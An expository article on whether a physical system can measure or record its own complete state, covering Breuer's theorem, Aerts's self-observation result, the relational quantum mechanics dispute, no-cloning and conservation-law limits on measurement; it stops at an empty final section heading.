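# Physical limits on a system measuring or recording its own complete state

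## States, records and observers inside the system they measure

Measuring instruments, computer memories and brains are physical objects, and their own physical states change when they take a reading or store a fact. This raises the question of whether such a system can measure or record its own complete state. The philosopher Karl Popper applied paradoxes of self-reference to physics in two 1950 papers, which the physicist Svozil, in *Physical Unknowables*, calls almost forgotten. Later answers draw on classical mechanics, quantum theory, thermodynamics and mathematical logic.

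Suppose a computer has to list everything in its memory and store the list in that same memory. Writing the list changes the memory, so a list of what was there beforehand is out of date by the time the program finishes. A list of the final contents would need an entry for every bit of the list itself. Space is also a problem, because a full list of a billion arbitrary bits takes a billion bits, and the program needs memory to run.

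A computer faces a version of this problem when it hibernates, saving the contents of its memory to disk and switching off. On Linux, the program in charge keeps running but first freezes the other user programs, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Documentation for userland software suspend interface*. Restoring the saved image is harder because the system cannot load it straight into its original locations. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a half-restored system would be inconsistent and would fail. The system instead loads the image into unused memory and then copies it back in one uninterrupted step, so the image can take up at most half of the memory. Hibernation works because the disk is outside the memory that the image describes and because most of the machine is paused in the meantime.

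### A machine with three bits

The complete state of a system specifies everything about it that could differ at a given moment, according to the theory describing it. The state space is the set of all complete states the theory allows. For example, a machine with three bits, a, b and c, could be in the complete state 101, meaning that a is 1, b is 0 and c is 1. Its state space has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 members, from 000 to 111.

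Which state counts as complete depends on the theory. For the designer of a digital machine, it is the logical state, meaning the values of the bits and registers, because these alone determine how the computation continues. A physicist would also include the physical details of how each bit is stored, which might be as an electric charge on a tiny capacitor. This complete physical description, down to particles and fields, is the microstate. An enormous number of microstates correspond to the same logical state, such as 101, so two machines can have the same logical state while differing in nearly every atom.

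Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) gave the standard example of a logical state. Turing's machine reads and writes symbols on a tape divided into squares, and at any moment it is in one of finitely many internal conditions. Its "complete configuration" consists of all the symbols on the tape, the number of the square under the reading head, and the current internal condition. The machine's fixed rules determine its next step from this configuration, regardless of the physical details of the ink and paper.

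A record is a physical state of a system that is correlated with a state of that system or another, and that someone or something can consult later. The apparatus is the part of a system that carries the record. In the three-bit machine, let c be the apparatus. An observer who looks only at c has only part of the complete state, its restriction to c. The restriction of 101 to c is 1, and the states 001, 011 and 111 have the same restriction.

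### Measurement as an interaction

For c to carry a record of a, the two bits have to interact. Suppose c starts at 0, its ready state, and one step of the machine flips c if a is 1 and leaves it alone if a is 0. Then 000 stays 000, 100 becomes 101, 010 stays 010, and 110 becomes 111, so c ends up equal to a in every case.

In *Theory of the Universal Wave Function*, the physicist Everett defines measurement as an interaction that correlates a quantity in one system with a quantity in another. He sees no fundamental difference between measuring apparatus and other physical systems. He adds that the interaction must not spoil the quantity it measures. If an interaction scrambled bit a at random and then copied the scrambled value into bit c, the two bits would agree, but c would give no information about a's original value.

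In an example Everett took from John von Neumann, a meter needle at position r measures the position q of a particle. While the two interact, the needle moves at a speed proportional to q, so that after a time t it has moved by the distance qt. The interaction does not change the spread of possible values of q. The longer it lasts, the further apart the needle positions for different values of q become, and the sharper the correlation between needle and particle.

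Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, splits an observation into three mappings. The first takes the states of the system and the observer to a joint state, the second restricts the joint state to the observer, and the third converts the result to "yes" or "no". In the three-bit machine, the first mapping is the flipping step, the second drops a and b, and the third assigns "yes" to c = 1. The outcome is "yes" exactly when a is 1, regardless of b. Aerts counts an observation as perfect only if it is reliable for every state of the system, because otherwise a detector stuck on "yes" would count as perfect whenever the correct answer was "yes".

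An embedded observer is a physical part of the system it observes, as c is part of the three-bit machine. An external observer is outside the system. For example, a second machine with three spare bits could copy a, b and c onto them and hold the first machine's complete logical state. Turing describes a machine of this sort, which writes the successive complete configurations of another machine on its own tape. Classical physics usually treats the observer as external and assumes that one can calculate and correct for any disturbance the measurement causes.

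If the observer's own change is too large to neglect, one can redefine the studied system to include the observer, as *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism* does. According to Svozil, information crosses the cut between an embedded observer and the object in both directions, and which side is called the "apparatus" is a convention.

None of this requires a conscious observer. *Quantum Processes under Epistemic Constraints* (2026) defines observers as movable automata with a memory, a clock, and input and output channels. Everett considers machines that record past sensory data and their own past configurations, and assumes for convenience that the current configuration is recorded in memory immediately. This assumption causes no problem if "configuration" means only the parts of the machine outside the memory, but if it includes the memory,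 the memory must record its own current state, which is the problem of the computer and its list.

### Four different tasks

"Knowing one's own state" can mean several things, and an argument against one of them may not apply to the others. The differences become clear if the three-bit machine also has a second kind of step, which swaps the values of a and b and leaves c unchanged.

Measuring the present state requires a record that matches the state at the moment the record exists. Suppose the machine is in state 100 and copies a into c, which puts it in state 101. The record matches a, but making it changed c, which is also part of the complete state. A record of the complete present state would have to match a, b and c together, after every change caused by the recording itself.

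Recording a past state looks easier, since the record only has to match the state as it was. If a and b now exchange values, 101 becomes 011. The apparatus still correctly records a's value from one step earlier, but that record is out of date because a is now 0. For a system that never stops changing, the delay can also grow. Svozil recalls Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, whose autobiography covers far less time than he spends writing it, so he falls further behind with every volume.

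A correct prediction is a record that matches a future state. In the three-bit machine, copying b into c just before the exchange predicts a, because c will match a just after it. The predictor therefore needs the rule of change as well as the data. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence with both, which could work out the whole future and past from the positions of all bodies and the forces on them at one instant. His description leaves open whether this intelligence is itself made of some of those bodies.

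An interaction can record an object's earlier state without recording its present one. If a and c swap values, c ends up with the old value of a, but a now holds the old value of c, so a second reading of a would not confirm the first. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, distinguish retrodiction, which is learning about an object's earlier state, from prediction and from repeatable measurement, which allows both retrodiction and prediction. Wolpert (2007), however, argues in *Physical limits of inference* that devices for observation, prediction and recollection share a mathematical structure, so some limits may hold for all three.

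Interpreting a copy requires more than holding it. Suppose a measurement flips bit c if bit a is 1 and otherwise leaves c unchanged. If c is 1 afterwards, then a was 1 if c started at 0, and a was 0 if c started at 1. If nothing fixes c's starting value, the record gives no information about a. Gonda and colleagues point out that, in general, a record alone does not settle what the observer knows, because the inference also uses the details of the interaction and the possible ready states. They treat these as background knowledge, which need not be part of the record. A system that has to hold everything relevant to its own state inside itself would need room for that knowledge as well.

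### Quantum states

In quantum theory, the complete state of an isolated system is a pure state, which can be pictured as an arrow of length one in an abstract space. The pure states of a quantum bit are |0⟩, |1⟩ and every superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the bit's value gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Two states are orthogonal if their arrows are at right angles, as those of |0⟩ and |1⟩ are, and a suitable measurement can then distinguish them with certainty. Two systems are entangled when the pair has a pure state but neither system has one of its own. If a begins in a superposition and c begins in |0⟩, the copying step of the three-bit machine entangles them, leaving the pair in the state α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩. The restriction to c is then a mixed state, which gives the probabilities of 0 and 1 but omits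 the connection with a.

This holds for objects of any size, as long as the ordinary quantum equation of motion governs the whole interaction. Everett imagines a device that shifts a cannonball one foot to the left if a particle's spin is up and one foot to the right if it is down. If the spin starts in a superposition of up and down, the cannonball ends up without a definite position.

### The diagonal argument

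A diagonal argument is a proof that builds an object differing from every item on a list, usually by negating the item's answer about itself. Georg Cantor published the best-known one in 1891. Suppose that someone offers a list of all the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, beginning like this:

| | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 | Digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | **0** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sequence 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
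| Sequence 3 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Sequence 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| New sequence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Flipping each digit on the diagonal (0, 1, 1, 0 and so on) gives the new sequence. It differs from sequence 1 in the first digit, from sequence 2 in the second, and from sequence n in the nth, so it is not on the list. The same construction produces a missing sequence for any other list.

Kurt Gödel used this step in 1931 to build a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to a denial of its own provability, and Turing used it to show that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether that machine will go on printing digits for ever. (The mathematician William Lawvere later brought such proofs under one general theorem.)

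Turing thought that the version with flipped digits, although sound, might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave another. If the deciding machine existed, it could be used to build a machine H that examines all machines in turn, picks out those that print for ever, and copies one digit from each: the first digit of the first such machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. H would always have more digits to print, so it would be among the machines it picks out. When it reached itself, it would have to find a certain digit of its own output by running its own instructions up to that digit, but running them would require it to find the same digit again, and it would never finish. H would both print for ever and get stuck, so the deciding machine cannot exist.

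### Where the limits come from

The obstacles to self-measurement have four sources, and the three-bit machine has a small version of each. The apparatus c is part of the machine, so the machine's complete state determines the state of c, but the state of c need not determine the complete state. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a theorem about observers contained in the systems they measure, whether classical or quantum.

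If the bits are quantum bits, another question is what anyone, inside or outside, can read or copy from a single system in an unknown state. Busch's *Is the Quantum State (an) Observable?* collects the general proofs on reading such a state. Thermodynamics is also relevant because c must be at 0 before it can take another reading. Resetting c to 0 sends two different states to the same one, which no physical process can do without affecting its surroundings.

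A separate limit arises when a device is asked about its own answer. Suppose a machine must finish with a bit c at 1 if c finishes at 0, and at 0 if c finishes at 1. Neither final value meets this requirement, and extra memory would not help.

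## Breuer's theorem: a part cannot distinguish all states of the whole

The philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether that system changes deterministically or at random.

The simplest case requires only counting states. Suppose the three-bit machine has a larger apparatus, made up of bits b and c but not a. The apparatus has four possible states and the machine has eight, so each record is compatible with two states of the machine.

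| Record (b, c) | Possible states of the machine |
|---|---|
| 00 | 000 or 100 |
| 01 | 001 or 101 |
| 10 | 010 or 110 |
| 11 | 011 or 111 |

If a machine has three bits, a, b and c, and the apparatus consists of b and c, then a reading of 01 means the machine is in state 001 or 101, and the apparatus cannot distinguish the two. A different encoding would not help, because the apparatus has only four possible records for eight states. In general, an apparatus of k bits inside a machine of n independent bits leaves 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ possible states for each record, so even an apparatus containing all but one of the bits leaves two.

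### The conditions and the proof

The general proof uses two maps, which *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (Mayburov, 2012) also describes. The restriction map takes each state of the whole to its restriction to the apparatus, so it takes 101 to 01. The inference map takes each state of the apparatus to the set of states of the whole that an observer may infer from it. Each row of the table gives one value of the inference map.

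Breuer's first condition is that the apparatus is a proper part of the system. This means that at least two different states of the whole restrict to the same apparatus state. If the apparatus were the whole system, its state would trivially match the state of the whole.

The second condition, meshing, requires that any state of the whole inferred from a record include the apparatus in the state that forms the record. If b and c read 01, the inferred state of the machine cannot be 110, because b and c would then read 10. This condition is hard to reject for a record of the present, since a description of the whole includes a description of the apparatus.

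Suppose the apparatus could distinguish two different states of the whole, s and s′, that have the same restriction r. One record would then point to s and exclude s′, and another would point to s′ and exclude s. By meshing, a record that points to either state must be the state of the apparatus within it, which is r in both cases. The same record would therefore both point to s and exclude it, which is impossible.

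The proof does not refer to change over time, so it holds whether the system follows a deterministic or a random rule. It also applies to any kind of state, including lists of bits, positions and velocities of particles, and quantum states, as long as each state of the whole fixes a state of the apparatus. Taking many readings in succession does not avoid the limit, because information from earlier readings is either still in the apparatus, and so part of r, or no longer available.

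The apparatus can still measure any single bit outside itself, such as a, by copying it into c. The limit doesn't apply to an external observer measuring this machine, but the observer and the machine together form a larger system, and the proof applies to that system too. Breuer concluded that if a theory covers everything, no observer could distinguish all the states it allows for the world, because the theory covers every observer as well.

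### Why counting fails for continuous quantities

Mayburov thinks the reason for the theorem is obvious for classical systems: the apparatus is only part of the system, yet it would have to describe its own state and the state of everything else. Mayburov's earlier paper, *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism*, says that the apparatus has fewer degrees of freedom (independent quantities that can vary) than the whole. This explanation is enough when the number of states is finite, because the apparatus then has fewer states than the whole, but it is incomplete for continuous quantities, since a system with fewer of them does not necessarily have fewer states.

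Suppose a world consists of a number x and an apparatus, which is a pointer at position y, with x and y both between 0 and 1. A single number can encode both x and y if their digits alternate. For example, x = 0.1234… and y = 0.5678… combine into 0.15263748…, whose odd-numbered decimal places give x and even-numbered places give y. (Some numbers have two decimal forms, such as 0.5 and 0.4999…, so the code needs a rule for choosing one.) The pointer therefore has enough positions to give every state of this world its own label.

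Meshing rules the scheme out. The label for the state x = 0.1234…, y = 0.5678… is 0.1526…, but in that state the pointer is at 0.5678…. If the pointer moves to 0.1526…, the label describes a state the system is no longer in, just as the computer's list of its own memory was out of date once the program had written it.

Some pointer positions do label their own state correctly. For x = 0.1234…, the only such position begins 0.11213241. Its first, third, fifth and seventh digits are the first four digits of x, and its second, fourth, sixth and eighth digits are 1, 1, 2, 1, the first four digits of the pointer position. A pointer in this position encodes the complete state of its world, including its own position to every decimal place.

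However, x can change while the pointer stays where it is. If x were 0.9876…, the same pointer position would encode a false value. A part can therefore contain a true and complete description of the whole in particular states, but the theorem rules out a record that is reliable whichever state the whole is in.

### When a part does reveal the whole

Suppose a law of the three-bit machine makes c the exclusive-or of a and b, so that c is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they are equal. Then only four states are possible: 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two bits determine the third. If b is 0 and c is 1, then a must be 1, so the machine is in state 101.

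The apparatus is still physically smaller than the machine, but no two allowed states have the same restriction to b and c, so Breuer's first condition fails and the theorem does not apply. Whether an apparatus counts as a proper part in Breuer's sense therefore depends on both its size and which states the theory allows. An apparatus consisting of c alone still could not distinguish all the allowed states, since c = 1 in both 011 and 101.

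Ordinary measurements rely on the same effect on a smaller scale. If c starts at 0, copying a into it leaves only states in which a and c are equal. The record in c does not itself show that the copying happened. *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2021), by the physicists Muciño, Okon and Sudarsky, makes this point about Breuer's theorem. It argues that even if an apparatus has enough parts to encode everything outside it, an observer cannot tell from the apparatus alone whether those parts are correlated with what is outside. In the exclusive-or machine, the law guarantees the correlation, but an observer must know the law to use it.

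They also call the theorem's requirement "highly contentious", because they see no reason to expect the state of an apparatus to encode the state of the whole, and they doubt that the theorem has clear practical consequences. This objection is fair for most measurements, since a thermometer, for example, does not have to record the state of its own atoms. But the requirement does apply to a system meant to record its own complete state, because the part that holds the record would have to encode the state of the whole.

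A correlation that usually holds is weaker than a law. If c equals the exclusive-or of a and b in 99 cases out of 100, an observer who reads b and c can guess a correctly 99% of the time. But all eight states remain possible, so the apparatus still cannot distinguish the usual state from the exception.

A part may be unable to distinguish all states of the whole even if the system is compressible, meaning that a short description would suffice for all of its states. Suppose at most one of the three bits can be 1, so that the allowed states are 000, 001, 010 and 100. An external observer could number these four states and store the number in two bits. But an apparatus inside the machine consisting of a and b reads 00 in both 000 and 001. A part can distinguish all the allowed states only if each one puts that part in a different state, and regularities elsewhere in the system do not ensure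 this.

### Records of past states

Breuer's result concerns present states, and requiring meshing is natural only for them. A record of the past can correctly describe the apparatus in a state it has since left. In the world of x and the pointer, for example, a pointer now at 0.15263748… can record that x was 0.1234… and the pointer was at 0.5678… a moment ago.

Whether such a record can exist for every past state depends on how the world changes. If the rule of change is deterministic and reversible, and every combination of x and y can occur now, then two different present states with the same pointer position come from different past states. The pointer therefore cannot distinguish all past states, just as it cannot distinguish all present ones.

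The result is different if the interaction moves the pointer to the label for the old state and always sets x to 0. The pointer then holds a complete record of the old state. An observer who knows how the interaction works can also infer the complete present state, because x must be 0. If x later changes at random, the record remains complete, but the present state becomes uncertain again.

The three-bit machine cannot avoid the limit this way if all eight past states are possible, because four possible records cannot distinguish eight states, whatever their date. It can succeed if fewer past states are possible. For example, if b and c both started at 0, the machine began in 000 or 100, and copying a into c distinguishes these two complete past states.

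### The restriction in quantum theory

For quantum systems, Breuer takes the restriction to be the mixed state that gives the correct probabilities for every measurement on the apparatus alone. Consider a quantum bit a and an apparatus c in one of these two states:

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2 or (|0⟩|0⟩ − |1⟩|1⟩)/√2

The two states are orthogonal, so an external observer with access to both bits could distinguish them with certainty. Any measurement on c alone has the same outcome probabilities in both states. For example, reading its bit gives 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The two states therefore have the same restriction, and the apparatus cannot distinguish them. Mayburov notes that the same is true of any two states of the form α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩ that share the same |α| and the same |β|.

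The difference between the plus and the minus sign appears only in measurements that involve both bits. Breuer derives the corollary that an observer cannot measure the Einstein–Podolsky–Rosen correlations, which are characteristic of entangled systems, between itself and a system outside it. The property that c cannot measure belongs to a and c jointly, unlike in the classical case, where a one-bit apparatus cannot measure the value of another bit.

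Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse*, disputes Breuer's choice of restriction. According to Mayburov, the ordinary quantum formalism does not determine the restriction in a single run of an experiment, so Breuer had to assume it. Mayburov accepts the mixed state as a summary of many runs, but argues that in each run the restriction is either |0⟩ or |1⟩, at random. The choice affects whether an apparatus could tell a superposition from a random mixture, which Breuer discussed under the name "subjective decoherence". Mayburov's restriction still does not make complete self-measurement possible, because a single 0 or 1 does not reveal the sign either.

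### Aerts's theorem on self-observation

Others had connected measurement with self-reference before Breuer. In 1977 Maria Luisa Dalla Chiara did so in a paper on the quantum measurement problem, the problem of why a measurement has one definite result when the ordinary equation of motion leads to a superposition. She argued that a theory can treat any apparatus as one of its objects, but that an apparatus which turns a superposition into a single result is "necessarily only a metatheoretical object" (quoted in *Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, monism and quantum becoming*, 2013), meaning that it belongs to the language used to talk about the theory. In 1982 Asher Peres and Wojciech Zurek argued that quantum mechanics can describe anything but cannot include everything in one description, because whatever is used to check the description has to remain outside it.

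Aerts, who credits both Dalla Chiara and Breuer, proved that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. The proof concerns an observer that has to judge its own observations, rather than the relative sizes of a part and a whole.

In Aerts's terms, a property of a system is actual if a test for it is certain to give "yes", and the system's state is the collection of its actual properties. A property is classical if the answer to its test, "yes" or "no", is settled in advance. Every observer has at least one classical property, that its display currently indicates "yes", because reading the display again must give the same result.

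Perfect observation must be reliable for every state of the observed system. When the property is classical, it also requires that the observer be able to run the reversed test, in which "yes" and "no" are swapped.

To know its own complete state, an observer would have to observe each of its actual properties perfectly, including classical ones such as the state of the display. But an observer that can do this for the display has a further property, that of observing the display perfectly. Aerts shows that this property is also classical, so the observer would have to observe it perfectly too, including in the reversed form.

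Aerts then considers an observer state that gives the answer "no, I am not observing perfectly". If the answer is correct, the observation was perfect, so the answer should have been "yes". The contradiction resembles the liar paradox, which arises from the sentence "This sentence is false". Aerts concludes that the observer cannot perfectly observe its own perfection, and so cannot perfectly observe its own state.

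Aerts's proof assumes that an observer state that tests for imperfection is itself imperfect, but the definitions do not guarantee this. The conclusion still follows from the definitions by a shorter argument. To be perfect, an observer examining itself would have to give the right answer in all its states. It cannot, because in some of them it runs the reversed test and gives the opposite answer. The theorem therefore depends on this strict standard of perfection, and it might not apply to an observer that only has to be right while it is set to the right test.

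Aerts accepts that real observers can observe many properties perfectly with a high probability of success. On this account, however, they cannot observe whether a given observation was perfect. A second observer could check the first, but a third would then be needed to check the second. Aerts compares this to mathematics, where a stronger formal system can settle whether a weaker one is consistent but cannot settle its own consistency.

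### Self-measurement in relational quantum mechanics

Breuer's theorem became part of a dispute about relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation that Carlo Rovelli introduced in 1996. In this interpretation, a physical quantity has a value only relative to another system, and any physical system, even an electron, can serve as the "observer". If an observer O measures a quantity q of a system S and finds the value 1, then q is now 1 relative to O. But relative to a second observer P, who has not interacted with S or O, S and O together are still in a superposition.

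Rovelli's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* explains O's information about q as a correlation between q and O's pointer, as described by P. P can check whether the pointer matches q, without learning which value O found, by measuring S and O together; the pointer's position alone is not enough for this check.

In Rovelli's 1996 account, the observer O finds a definite value because O cannot give a full quantum description of its own interaction with the system S. Such a description would include O's correlations with itself, and Rovelli held that "there is no meaning in being correlated with oneself". He cited Breuer's theorem in support.

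In *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics*, Muciño, Okon and Sudarsky reject this use of the theorem. They argue that a limit on what an observer can describe does not explain a change in how a physical system behaves. Even if the ordinary description did break down, this would not explain why a definite value of q appears, or why each value has the probability that quantum theory assigns it. They add that O and S remain correlated when the definite value appears and the superposition disappears, so a ban on self-correlation would not address the problem.

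They also find the ban odd. The parts of a person are correlated with each other, since her left hand is never more than two metres from her right. A person as a whole is perfectly correlated with herself, because anyone given her state can predict it with certainty.

Rovelli (2021), in *A response to the Muciño-Okon-Sudarsky's Assessment of Relational Quantum Mechanics*, conceded that his 1996 remarks on self-measurement were vague and said later presentations had abandoned them. In those presentations, a system's variables describe how it affects other systems. Rovelli replied that one hand has a position relative to the other because there are two hands, and that a single hand with nothing else around it would have no position.

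Muciño, Okon and Sudarsky (2021), in *A reply to Rovelli's response to our "Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics"*, objected that Rovelli allows anything to count as a system, including a person, so the positions of a person's two hands are internal variables of one system. They also repeated that any variable is correlated with itself.

The critics are right that Breuer's theorem does not establish the relational rule. The theorem holds for the classical three-bit machine, in which a has a definite value whether or not b and c record it. So the fact that an apparatus cannot distinguish all states of the whole does not imply that the whole lacks a state, or that the values of its quantities are relative. The theorem also allows an apparatus to record many facts about the system it belongs to, whereas the relational rule excludes all self-measurement. However, a whole's perfect correlation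 with itself is not a counterexample to Breuer's theorem, because the theorem's first condition excludes that case.

Robson (2024), in *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality*, avoids the problem by taking it as an axiom that a system cannot measure itself and so cannot ascribe a quantum state to itself. Robson does this because critics have challenged the relevance of the theorems that Rovelli and others used to support this rule. An axiom needs no proof, but it should not make the rest of the interpretation unworkable, and the rule faces another difficulty on that point.

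According to *What Kind of Relationality does Quantum Mechanics Exhibit?* (2025), the rule has a good reason behind it, because observers who assign quantum states to themselves are liable to run into inconsistencies. But the rule makes it hard to explain how an observer, Alice, can know the result of her own measurement. If she can learn it only by interacting with another system, that interaction also has a result, which she can learn only through a further interaction. The regress never ends, so Alice can never use a result to conclude anything about the world.

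The paper favours Emily Adlam and Rovelli's modified version of the interpretation. This version adds the principle that if Alice measures a quantity and nothing destroys her record, Bob will find the same result when he measures the variable that holds the record. Alice still has no quantum state relative to herself, because a quantum state describes an interaction and she cannot interact with herself. But she can know her own "occurrent condition", and with it the result she obtained.

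## What quantum mechanics adds: copying and reading unknown states

Breuer's theorem does not rule out an external observer copying the whole three-bit machine. But if the machine's bits are quantum bits in an unknown state, even an external observer cannot copy them, however much memory it has.

### The no-cloning theorem

In 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, proved that no device can copy every quantum state. The proof uses the overlap of two states, written ⟨φ|ψ⟩, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are orthogonal, and otherwise has a magnitude between 0 and 1. When two states evolve under the same Schrödinger equation, their overlap doesn't change. When each system in a pair has its own state, the overlap between two states of the pair is the product of the overlaps between the individual systems' states.

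1. Suppose a copier turns |ψ⟩|0⟩ into |ψ⟩|ψ⟩, and |φ⟩|0⟩ into |φ⟩|φ⟩.
2. The overlap is ⟨φ|ψ⟩ before the copying and ⟨φ|ψ⟩² after it, and the two must be equal.
3. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so the states are either orthogonal or identical.

For example, |0⟩ and (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 have an overlap of about 0.71, but the pairs produced by perfect copying would have an overlap of 0.5. Changes elsewhere in the copier can only reduce the final overlap further, so they cannot restore it to 0.71.

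The three-bit machine's copying step instead turns a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into the entangled state α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩. Two separate copies would also include the terms αβ|0⟩|1⟩ and αβ|1⟩|0⟩, which are zero only if α or β is 0. The step therefore copies only |0⟩ and |1⟩.

The no-cloning theorem concerns only unknown states, since anyone who knows a state can prepare any number of systems in it. A computer can also copy ordinary bits, because the physical states that represent 0 and 1 are orthogonal, or very nearly so. It can therefore copy its whole logical state, but no general method can copy the unknown microstate of its chips.

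The theorem also prevents an observer from starting two experiments from the same unknown state. According to *Quantum mechanics from five physical assumptions* (2011), observers therefore have to cooperate to show that the order of two measurements makes no difference.

### Reading a single copy

If measurements could identify an unknown state, someone could use the result to prepare copies of it. The no-cloning theorem rules out such copying, so it also rules out identifying the state. In 1996 Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and Horace Yuen published a proof that covers any measuring scheme, including a series of measurements on the same system.

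A long series of measurements does not help. The whole series amounts to one interaction between the system and a large apparatus. To distinguish |ψ⟩ from |φ⟩ with certainty, the apparatus would have to end up in orthogonal states for the two inputs, which would make the final overlap 0. The interaction preserves overlap, so this cannot happen unless the overlap was 0 at the start.

Suppose an observer measures a bit in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ and gets 0. This shows only that α is not 0. If the measurement is repeatable, the bit is now in |0⟩, and further measurements give no more information about α and β. With a thousand bits prepared in the same way, the observer could measure some as before and estimate |α|² from the proportion of 0s, then use a different measurement on the rest to estimate the relation between α and β.

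Gentler measurements disturb a state less but also reveal less about it. D'Ariano and Yuen devised a scheme for measuring a single copy of a light field and found that it disturbs the state however weak the interaction is, because the apparatus has to start in a highly squeezed state. In a squeezed state, one quantity is very precise and a related one is very uncertain.

A system that tries to read its own unknown state has only one copy of that state. It could collect statistics over time only if something returned it to the same state before each reading. Each reset would also have to erase the earlier results or store them outside the system.

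### The best approximate copies

Physicists measure the quality of a copy by its fidelity, the probability that it would pass a test for the original state. One way to copy a quantum bit is to measure it and prepare a new one in the state that the result indicates. If p is the probability of getting 0, the new bit is |0⟩ with probability p, in which case it passes with probability p. It is |1⟩ with probability 1 − p, in which case it passes with probability 1 − p. The fidelity is therefore p² + (1 − p)². If every pure state is equally likely, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the average fidelity is 2/3. No other measurement gives a better average.

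A machine that copies without measuring does better. Vladimír Bužek and Mark Hillery described one in 1996 that turns one quantum bit into two imperfect copies. If the original is |0⟩, both copies are 0 with probability 2/3, and exactly one of them is 0 with probability 1/3. Each copy therefore has a fidelity of 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. The fidelity is the same for every original state, and later proofs showed that no machine of this kind can exceed it.

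Measuring an unknown state and re-preparing it soon becomes almost useless as the system grows. Ten quantum bits have 1,024 mutually orthogonal states, so the best average fidelity from measuring a single copy is 2/1,025, or about 0.2%.

### Moving a state without copying it

A swap turns |ψ⟩|0⟩ into |0⟩|ψ⟩, so the memory receives the whole unknown state and the original system loses it. *Do qubits dream of entangled sheep?* (Brodutch, Lupu-Gladstein and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a measurement by an observer with a quantum memory. The paper compares it with a von Neumann measurement, which copies the value of one chosen quantity, and with a swap followed by decoherence. In decoherence, interactions with the surroundings spread information about one quantity and so hide superpositions of its values.

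| | Von Neumann measurement | Swap | Swap with decoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does repeating it give the same result? | Yes | No | No |
| Can others receive copies of the result? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it free of quantum uncertainty? | No | Yes | No |
| Can one undo it without access to the surroundings? | No | Yes | No |

According to Brodutch and colleagues, an ordinary photon detector works much like a swap with decoherence, because it absorbs the light and amplifies the result. Optical quantum memories, which store the state of a light pulse in a material, come closer to a pure swap.

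Brodutch and colleagues say that after a swap the observer "knows" everything about the system's earlier state. This knowledge is unusual because the observer cannot copy the memory or read the amplitudes α and β from it. Someone can consult the record later, but the first attempt to read it will generally spoil it.

Teleportation also moves a state without copying it. The sender and receiver each hold one qubit of an entangled pair. The sender jointly measures her half of the pair and a third qubit, which is in the unknown state, and tells the receiver which of four results she got. Each result corresponds to a fixed operation, which the receiver applies to put his qubit into the unknown state. The third qubit is no longer in that state. All four results are equally likely whatever the state was, so neither person learns anything about it.

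A machine can preserve an unknown state of one of its parts, a, by swapping it with the state of another part, c. If c starts in |0⟩, it ends up with a's old state, including any entanglement a had with other systems, and a ends up in |0⟩. The swap moves the state without copying it, so the machine has no second copy to serve as a record.

### Conservation laws and accurate measurement

A conservation law can prevent an observer from measuring even a single quantity exactly. Eugene Wigner showed this in 1952 with an example that *‘Measurement of Quantum Mechanical Operators’ Revisited* (Loveridge and Busch, 2011) reconstructs.

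Suppose an apparatus finds out whether a particle's spin points left or right, without changing a spin that already points left or right. A spin pointing up is an equal superposition of left and right with a plus sign, and a spin pointing down is the same with a minus sign. After the measurement, the two cases become:

(|left⟩|L⟩ + |right⟩|R⟩)/√2 and (|left⟩|L⟩ − |right⟩|R⟩)/√2

Here L and R are orthogonal states of the pointer. The average total angular momentum along the vertical axis is the same in both cases. The sign could affect it only through terms that connect the left and right branches, and these are all 0 because the two spin states are orthogonal and so are the two pointer states. But before the measurement the totals differed by one unit, since one spin pointed up and the other down. The measurement would therefore violate conservation of angular momentum.

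Wigner solved this by allowing a third pointer reading, "undetermined". In his model, the apparatus starts in a superposition of n different amounts of angular momentum, and the third reading appears with probability 1/(2n − 1). This is 1/3 when n is 2 and about 0.5% when n is 100, so a large enough apparatus can measure almost exactly.

Huzihiro Araki and Mutsuo Yanase generalised the result in 1960. Their theorem concerns conserved quantities, such as angular momentum, whose total is the sum of the amounts in the object and the apparatus. An exact and repeatable measurement is possible only for quantities that are compatible with the conserved one, meaning that the order of measuring them makes no difference. Loveridge and Busch show that giving up repeatability does not avoid the limit if the pointer's position is compatible with the conserved quantity. If it is not compatible, then by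 the same theorem no one can read the pointer exactly and repeatably.

*Can we accurately read or write quantum data?* (Stoica, 2024) surveys later extensions to deliberately imprecise measurements and to conserved quantities with a continuous and unlimited range. Stoica also proves that no measurement can be exact if the total energy has a minimum, as physicists usually assume. The proof relies on a mathematical result about such systems. If a pointer is certain to show a particular reading throughout some interval of time, however short, then it was certain to show that reading at all earlier times, so it could never have been in its ready state. This rules out perfect accuracy but sets no minimum error.

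These limits matter more for an embedded observer, because its apparatus cannot be larger than the system it belongs to. A bigger apparatus can measure the rest of the system more accurately, but it leaves less of the system outside itself, and a complete self-record would also have to describe the apparatus's own state.

### Subjective decoherence

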